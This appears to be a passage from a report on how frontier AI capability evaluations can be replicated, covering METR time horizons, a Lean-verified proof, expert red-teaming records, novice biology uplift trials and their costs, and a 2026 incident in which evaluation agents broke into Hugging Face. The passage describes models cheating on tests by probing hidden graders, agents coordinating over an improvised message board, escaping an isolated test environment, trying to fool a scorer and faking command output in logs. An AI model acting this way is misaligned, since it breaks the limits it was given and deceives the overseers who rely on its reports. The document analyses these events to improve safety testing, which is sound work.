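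The choice of analysis can also change the result substantially. In its March account, METR observed that capable models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve fitted to success rates across task lengths. As an experiment, it counted every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve could now drop more steeply. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

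Even when a time horizon replicates, it applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR (2026) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

The method is weakest for the newest models because the suite contains few long tasks. In January it had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five. The other 26 had estimated times, and METR thinks about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

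In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same software, where METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

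| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

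Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model achieves within the rules. It makes less sense in an inability argument, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Excluding those runs avoids that mistake, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes overstates Sol's skill at the tasks. But if the safety case also claims that the model can't break out of its test environment, the exploits are evidence against that claim, and evaluators shouldn't discard them.

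A better remedy is to close each loophole and rerun the task. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may also affect how often models cheat, so testers should vary the wording too. The high estimate would have been nearer the truth if Sol then solved the tasks honestly, and the low one if it failed them.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but it is weaker than a measurement, since part of the evidence came from the developer and a trend can't rule out a sudden jump. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, and said the review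 had not changed its conclusions.

The update METR published on 20 November includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Longer tasks help, but they are slow to build and take people a long time to complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

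### Results that anyone can check

Some successes produce a result that outsiders can test without using the model. The clearest example is a formally verified proof, which is written so that a computer can check every step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checkable proofs. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two groups used several independent checking programs. Two of these programs have been formally proved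 unable to accept an incorrect argument.

A proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the last, but someone must also check that the code states the right theorem, since an easier statement with the same name would pass too. On the day of the announcement, IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* listed a mismatched statement among the open questions, along with possible hidden assumptions. By the time IBTimes Australia published *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in the Mathlib library.

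One verified success is enough to establish that Claude, working with Alpöge, could produce this proof, because most of the usual doubts about a single success don't apply. Several separately written checkers are unlikely to share the same fault, and a model can't recall a proof that nobody had written down. Even if luck played a part in finding the proof, the proof is still valid.

One proof doesn't show how reliably Claude could solve problems of similar difficulty. Estimating that would require knowing how many it had attempted and how many it had failed, because a model that solves one such problem in 200 may produce as good a proof as a model that solves half of them. The certificate also doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's and how much was Alpöge's. By his own account, Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went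 beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A safety case could cite the proof as evidence of what an expert can do with the model, but it would need other evidence about a user who couldn't have chosen the approach.

A formal check establishes only the statement that was checked, which here is the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says that he and Claude have also proved the generalised version, a much broader statement on which many other results depend, but the certificate does not cover it. Nor does the certificate cover his four-page note, which describes the work in ordinary prose, and he has acknowledged that some of his descriptions may need correction. A developer that publishes a batch of mathematical results by a model should likewise list the formally checked ones separately. Those can count at once, but a mathematician needs to read the rest, and running the model again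 would not replace that review.

A software exploit that runs on a test machine shows only that the model can write one for that machine, so OpenAI had Astra repeat its browser attack on the official release. Such a check supports a safety case only to the extent that what testers check matches what the safety case claims.

### Findings from expert red-teaming

In red-teaming for dangerous capabilities, a specialist such as a virologist questions a model at length and judges how much its answers would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups this method with studies of human uplift in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Both methods are slower than automated tests but can probe complicated scenarios more deeply and give better evidence about the real world.

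Red-teaming is valuable because the expert is free to choose each question in light of the last answer, but this freedom also makes it hard to repeat. The model words its answers differently every time, so a second conversation diverges from the first after a few exchanges. The result also depends on the expert's own knowledge. A virologist may silently correct a mistake in the model's advice and conclude that the advice was sound. A second expert who doesn't make that correction will report that the model failed, even though its answers were just as good.

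Experts may disagree about the worth of answers even when the answers are on file. SecureBio's experts had doubts even about the Astra answer that earned full credit. The same problem arises outside biology in METR's November update, where models had to design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's employees judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the employees considered none of the designs useful. More attempts by the models could show whether that was bad luck, but only different judges could show whether it was due to the tastes of METR's staff.

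A good record would remove much of the difficulty. It should contain:

- the exact model version, its settings, and any filters that were active;
- every conversation in full, including those that led nowhere;
- the expert's training, the hours spent, and any books, websites or colleagues consulted;
- the goal and the scoring criteria, both fixed before the first question;
- the expert's reasons for the score, including any gaps that the expert had to fill.

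Without the unsuccessful conversations, nobody can tell whether the expert succeeded on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. The notes on outside help matter for the same reason as the unpublished prompts in Anthropic's enzyme search.

With such a record, testers can repeat the finding in two ways. The easier way is a replay, in which they load the saved conversation up to the last question and have the model answer it again, say 20 times. If 4 of the 20 answers contain the dangerous advice, the success rate at that point is about 20%, with a confidence interval of 6% to 44%. A replay shows whether the answer was a fluke, but not whether anyone else would have reached that question.

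To find out whether someone else could get the same advice from the model, testers need a second expert who knows the goal but hasn't seen the transcript. If replaying the first expert's questions works and the second expert fails, the model can give the advice, but getting it takes skill or luck. This should give a developer only limited reassurance, because an attacker who obtains the first expert's questions needs neither skill nor luck. If the replay and the second expert both fail, testers should first check whether the filters have changed.

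Testers can repeat the scoring on its own by giving the saved answers to a second grader who doesn't know the first grader's scores. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead, because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on about 82% of them. The comparison should include some answers known to be useless and some known to deserve full marks, to show whether the graders can tell them apart.

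### Whether a common standard exists

No common standard for replication seems to exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 developers and finds nine recurring elements, none of which is replication. The closest is full elicitation, the intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model, and only seven of the 12 policies include it. Nine policies cover when and how often to run evaluations. Policies that cover the same subject also differ in their approach. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

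The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to a standard. Its list of good practices for comparing models includes:

- prompting each model in the same way;
- making sure that test questions haven't leaked into the training data;
- finding out whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance;
- doing several runs with varied prompts to see whether the results are consistent;
- comparing the results of different kinds of assessment on the same model.

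The last two items on the list amount to replication, one by the same team with a changed prompt and the other with a different test. But the list doesn't specify how many runs to do or how to handle conflicting results. The Forum calls its report a snapshot of current practice in a fast-moving field. The report doesn't cover third-party assessments, so it gives no guidance on independent replication.

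The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, under Measure 4.1, which METR's comparison quotes. Developers must define these tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add propensities and risk estimates. They must also include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model".

Under that last requirement, every signatory must always have some tier that it can say its model hasn't reached. This is a claim that a capability is absent, so it needs many well-elicited failures to support it. Even if a tier is measurable, it may be unclear whether a model has reached it. For example, if a tier were defined by a 50-hour time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it if cheating runs counted as failures and above it if testers left them out. A usable tier would have to specify the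 scoring rule along with the number.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess whether their models have reached them. The provision that METR quotes leaves the method to the developer.

A single required number of runs would be a poor standard because one run is enough for a verified proof, while ten are too few to exclude a rare success on a coding task. Developers could more easily agree on what to report with every result: the model version, the number of attempts (including failures), the computing budget, how cheating was handled, and the interval around the success rate. AISI and METR already publish most of this.

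## When replication is costly

Rerunning a short coding task 59 times takes some computing and perhaps a day. Repeating a study of what people can do with a model's help may take a year and cost millions of dollars. Participants have to attend for weeks, laboratories have limited bench space, and tests that last for days use a lot of computing even when the model fails. METR is short of long tasks partly because a skilled person has to do each one first. Experts' time may be the hardest to get. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished mathematics problems, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the organisers must find that effort again for every new system.

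According to METR (2026), developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. METR was reflecting on a trial that one of its researchers helped run, which took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models during that time. A developer may therefore release a model knowing exactly how it scores on automated tests but very little about what a person could do with it.

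### A trial with 153 novices

That trial is the largest published study of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen.

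All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no teaching in the science. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

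The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to a quarter of what it would have been, or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. A developer therefore can't cite this trial as proof that the models gave no uplift, and no one can conclude from it that they made novices worse.

Other results from the trial point weakly towards some uplift. On the core task that participants completed most often, 69% of those with AI models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an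 86% probability of any improvement. The 1.42 figure is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the interval includes no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished and that the main analysis was uninformative.

The trial was too small because its planners expected far more people to succeed. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that wide. Specialists and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

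It is also unclear how well the trial represents a real attempt. The organisers made the work easier by supplying the materials and splitting it into separate tasks. But 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer than four hours. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, was one of three funders. It was consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and registering the main analysis in advance left little room for a funder's preferences to influence the result.

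### What the trial can say about newer models

Participants gained access to GPT-5 during the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

There is some evidence that such a trial would find more uplift. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One core task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so the rest seemed to have lacked the manual skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56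 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Others used an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had a real chance of succeeding when they reached the bench, so the success rate there could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original figures.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. When older models' mistakes partly explain a weak negative result, a developer can't assume the result holds for a new model. The finding doesn't prove, however, that newer models would get novices through the whole sequence.

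### How many people a clear answer takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model doubles novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 people per group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

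| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 7.1% | About 2,000 |
| 50% | 71% | 82 |

The last two rows both describe a 1.42-fold improvement. Detecting it takes thousands of people when almost everyone fails the task, but a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would be almost large enough when half of people succeed without help. Testers with a limited budget should therefore measure intermediate steps as well as the finished result, and run a pilot to find out how often people succeed without help.

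METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, 864 participants would cost $10.7 million. The true figure would be lower, since METR says most of the costs are fixed. But finding 864 willing novices and somewhere for them to work would still take a long time.

### Success at a higher budget

When the cost is computing, the difficulty is deciding when to stop paying. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 mathematical conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none.

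Astra solved a third problem in the same run, but only because an accounting error let it spend more than $300. Astra's prices weren't yet public, so Epoch AI used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit had actually cost more than $540. Epoch AI later excluded the third solution, which had cost $405 at the true prices. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the correction is imperfect, because the model had paced its work for the larger budget.

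Epoch AI made extra attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
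| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the $220,000 went on finding out which problems Astra could solve, so someone with much less money could still use the capability. Three attempts at problem 571 alone would cost about $1,850, if failures cost as much as the success did. Each of the three problems missing from the official score had at least one solution that cost less than $1,000, which is the budget of the data analyst in the cyber template. A developer that tested only at $300 and claimed that an attacker with that budget couldn't succeed would be wrong about all three.

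The same reasoning applies beyond mathematics to a search for software vulnerabilities. A claim that a model can't do something should specify how much spending it covers, and testers should spend at least that much.

The failures are weak evidence too. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, two to five on each, and solved none. Three failures on a problem exclude only success rates above 63%. Excluding a 5% success rate on every one of the 68 problems would take 59 failures on each, or about $1.2 million at $300 an attempt, and would not rule out higher success rates with larger budgets.

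Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. This shows how quickly a list of things models can't do can go out of date, although Astra might not have been able to find these solutions, which may have come from stronger systems or larger budgets.

### Two research projects

Expert grading can limit a study to a handful of cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had that paper's authors grade the agents' paper as if for a leading conference. The agents could not have memorised the answer or looked it up, and the graders had spent months on the same question. But careful grading takes an expert days, so the study covered only two papers.

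For each of the two papers, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and further computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and settled for negative results. A repeat run on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same problems.

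Even if the two questions were a random sample of research questions, two failures would rule out only success rates above 78%. Counting all five of the study's runs wouldn't help much, because two were pilots without extended reasoning and all five concerned the same two papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results early evidence.

The logs are more informative than the count. Both main runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the instructions had encouraged the agents to use it. Better software might easily fix that, so it is weak support for an inability argument. The agents also tended to answer serious criticism by adding caveats. This looks harder to fix, because they had dozens of rounds of review in which to respond differently.

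For a safety case, the study is decent evidence that these agents, working on their own, would rarely produce a publishable paper. It does little to support the claim that no realistic setup could automate such research.

### Cheaper proxies

The obvious way to save money is to test something easier to measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets for which expert figures were available.

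Taken alone, this study suggests large uplift, while the headline result of Hong and colleagues suggests none. Both can be right, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. As with the proxy tasks in the cyber template, a low score would have been reassuring, but a high score doesn't establish whether the models help people do the work. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so uplift could grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models stay the same.

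Proxies can be expensive to build. METR estimates that two leading biology question sets cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, comparable to the cost of the laboratory trial. Testers can rerun a question set on a new model for very little, but METR notes that models beat most sets within months, after which high scores no longer distinguish between models. Developers keep making new ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. These may be closer than textbook questions to what novices struggle with.

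Old trials can also provide proxies. Testers could give a new model the questions that novices asked in 2025 and have specialists mark the answers. This would show whether the model avoids the old mistakes when a novice words a question badly, but not how the novice would have used a better answer.

AI reviewers might be able to replace expert graders. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected every paper they were given. Including a few good papers would have tested this with little extra effort.

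### Testing in stages

A developer can limit the cost by investigating in stages. It can begin with automated tests, go on to a small study of the steps where novices usually fail, and run a full trial only if the answer is still unclear. It should write down the rule for moving to the next stage before seeing the first result, or it will be tempted to stop at whichever stage gives the most convenient answer.

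Testers can also divide the full trial into stages, but each look at the results is another chance of a false alarm. If they look twice and use the ordinary 5% standard both times, the overall chance rises to about 8%. A common correction is to declare an effect only if the *p*-value is below about 0.029 at either look. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, this design needs up to 480 people per group instead of 432. If the rise is real, there is a 46% chance of detecting it after 240 people per group, so the trial needs about 370 per group on average.

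Stopping a trial early because the intervention seems to have no effect is riskier. Halfway through a trial like Hong and colleagues', each group might have two or three successes, so almost any difference between the groups could be luck.

If a test needs only computing, testers who want to know only whether the model can do the task at all can stop at the first verified success. Otherwise, they should continue until they have spent as much as the attacker in the safety case could.

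### Pooling and sharing trials

METR proposes trials about twice a year, separate from the release schedule, to check whether developers are still interpreting the cheaper tests correctly. Combining the trials' results would also make up for small samples. A single trial with 76 people per group has about a 22% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with the two-sided test used above, while three such trials combined have about a 52% chance and six have about 82%. But six trials would take three years, and by then hardly anyone would still be using the models tested in the first.

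Pooling evidence across models works better for finding a capability than for ruling one out. If an older model gave novices real help, its stronger successor probably does too. If the older model gave none, the successor might have improved enough to matter. A developer can therefore add an adverse capability to a safety case on pooled evidence, but should be much more reluctant to remove one.

Developers can also share the cost of a trial. Three separate trials, each with two groups of 432 people, would need 2,592 participants. One trial with three models and a shared comparison group would need 1,728, a third fewer. Hong and colleagues used models from three developers but let participants switch freely between them. This was realistic, since an attacker would do the same, but the result can't be attributed to any one model. A company that wants evidence about its own product needs a group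 that uses only that product. It may also have to hand an unreleased model to a trial partly funded by its competitors, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### What waiting costs

The remaining option is to assume the capability exists and keep safeguards in place until someone has tested for it. This is often the better choice under the decision rule for weighing false entries against omissions, but the rule does not settle whether the developer should also pay for a trial.

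In the following illustrative comparison, only the trial's price of $1.9 million is real. The trial takes eight months, about as long as Hong and colleagues' trial took from its first session to publication. The model stays in use for a year, and safeguards cost $1 million a month in staff, computing and lost customers. The trial has a 30% chance of giving a negative result clear enough for the developer to drop the safeguards for the last four months.

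| Policy | Expected cost of safeguards | Cost of the trial | Total for the developer | Months without safeguards before the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards all year, no trial | $12.0 million | None | $12.0 million | 0 |
| Safeguards at once, plus a trial | $10.8 million | $1.9 million | $12.7 million | 0 |
| Trial first, then safeguards unless the result is clearly negative | $2.8 million | $1.9 million | $4.7 million | 8 |

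The third policy saves the developer $8 million compared with the second, but it leaves the public unprotected for eight months. If the safeguards would prevent a disaster that costs $10 billion, the saving is worthwhile only if going without them adds less than a 1-in-1,250 chance of that disaster. Few developers could show that the added risk is this low for a capability they haven't yet tested.

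Comparing the first two policies shows that the trial costs slightly more than it saves. The 30% estimate is also probably too high, since a trial with 153 people is unlikely to give a clear negative result. A trial with 864 people might, but if it cost anywhere near $10.7 million, it would cost far more than the $4 million that even a certain negative result would save. If three developers split the $1.9 million cost and the result applied to all their models, each would spend $11.4 million in total, and the trial would be worth running for the savings alone.

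A trial can also show that the safeguards are too weak, a benefit the table leaves out. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The public would benefit most from such a warning, so governments have good reason to help pay for trials.

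METR adds that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. It also says that releasing a model now and learning from the next trial makes sense only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company that publishes its model's weights can't do that, so it would have to run the trial first.

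## When replication is impossible or unsafe

With enough money, somebody could repeat the novice trial or attempt every Erdős problem 59 times, but other events are impossible or too dangerous to repeat. The event may have depended on conditions that nobody can restore, such as a software flaw since fixed. Repeating it may endanger people who never agreed to take part. The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model, or may be the only one with the model and the data, so nobody else can check what it reports.

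All four obstacles apply to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cyber test in which each agent must attack a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Most of those later involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters to measure what the models could do.

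Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave one another messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The agents got onto the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and combined these with previously unknown flaws to enter the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part.

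Most of them wanted to know how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks by a forbidden route, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They were wrong, and would have received full marks if they had submitted the answers.

An exact repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would need the same model and the same flaws, and would mean attacking Hugging Face again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, it also moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the package service from the test environment. Hugging Face locked the agents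 out.

### What the logs could settle

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

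Hugging Face had its own record of more than 17,000 reconstructed events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same event, one from the attacker's side and the other from the target's, which establishes that it happened at least as firmly as a rerun would.

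The logs also allow some comparisons without a new experiment. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is good evidence that agents turned to the board because their tasks were hopeless. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the longer they worked, and an agent with a hopeless task has reason to keep working.

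The agents' motives were harder to establish. Based on Hugging Face's account, Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. Hugging Face didn't have the agents' written reasoning, which contradicts this. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that considered the attack a legitimate part of its task, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think most were after the scorer. This matters in practice because removing the solutions from Hugging Face would not have deterred an agent that wanted to study the scorer.

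Some doubts remain about the records themselves. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had faked the recorded output of commands. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but couldn't rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI keeps a separate record that the agents couldn't reach. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

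They also had too much material to read, so they used roughly $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It had also taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them about the other agents, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

### Capability, propensity and the safeguards

The incident is very strong evidence of capability for a single event. A leaked answer or a faulty grader can't produce a break-in at another company. Within 13 hours of first running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. Other agents repeated the first successful attack during the incident, and a Sol agent separately reproduced a later one. A safety case that relied on these agents being unable to do this would have to drop that claim immediately.

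It is less clear whether the capability belongs to a single agent or to the group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even if it ran for a very long time. An accurate entry would therefore attribute the whole attack to many agents working over several days with a shared message board and large budgets, not to a single copy of the model. The entry for Sol should be narrower still, because its agents could read other agents' discoveries on the board. Their success shows that Sol can carry out such attacks, but not that it could have devised them.

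The evidence on propensity is easy to overstate. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined, but they had already found the board, where hundreds of others were working on the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% ever used the board. The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 decisions to join can't be treated as independent observations.

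*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about how to investigate such events, points out that researchers who looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign reasons. Here the agents' reasoning rules out the most benign one, that they thought they had permission, but we can't tell from it how often a new group of agents would begin the same search. Testers can at least measure milder behaviour of the same kind without endangering anyone. For example, The Decoder reports that AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in 12.6% of its cyber test runs.

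The conclusion about the test environment's isolation is much firmer, because the isolation failed repeatedly. Agents had reached the internet through the package service by 26 May, and others took administrator control of the service on 26 June. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, but within two days agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. Nobody could repeat the Hugging Face break-in on purpose, but the escape that made it possible had happened before, and it happened again after the service was rebuilt.

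The incident is much weaker evidence about the safeguards on OpenAI's products, because these were switched off. OpenAI says that its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff followed an alert to the ExploitGym run and its message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An unannounced drill could test how staff respond to an alert, which running old logs through a new monitor can't do.

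### Resampling

Resampling means repeatedly restarting a model from a saved point and counting how often it takes the same step. Testers give the model the transcript of everything the agent had seen before a decision, let it choose its next action, and record the choice without running it, so nobody gets attacked. They don't have to restore the old flaws either, because the transcript already contains whatever the flawed software returned.

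Suppose testers restart an agent 100 times from the moment it first reads about the attack on Hugging Face, and it joins the attack 90 times. When they delete the messages from agents that have already joined, it joins 40 times. When they restore those messages and add a reminder that only the target server is in scope, it joins five times. In this invented example, messages from agents that have joined have a large effect on the agent's choice, and a clear instruction has a larger one. The original logs could not separate the two effects, because every agent on the board saw much the same messages.

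Testers can estimate how often the whole sequence would occur by multiplying the rates at successive decisions. If 5% of agents find the board, 80% of those post on it, and 90% of those that post join an attack, the overall rate is 3.6%. The starting points have to come from a fair sample of all runs that reached each decision. If testers took them only from agents that went on to attack, they would overestimate the danger.

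The method works best for one step at a time. Once the model does something it didn't do in the original run, somebody has to invent the result of that action, and the exercise becomes a simulation. Resampling also requires access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. But OpenAI still has the weights, so it could later allow resampling on a secure, disconnected system. It could start sooner with Sol, which is still in use and appears in 122 of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received.

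To resample an important decision, a developer needs its full context as well as the saved model. The developer should also store the logs where agents can't write to them and record the time of every action. The transcripts from OpenAI lacked those times, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them before they could work out which agent had influenced which.

### Simulation

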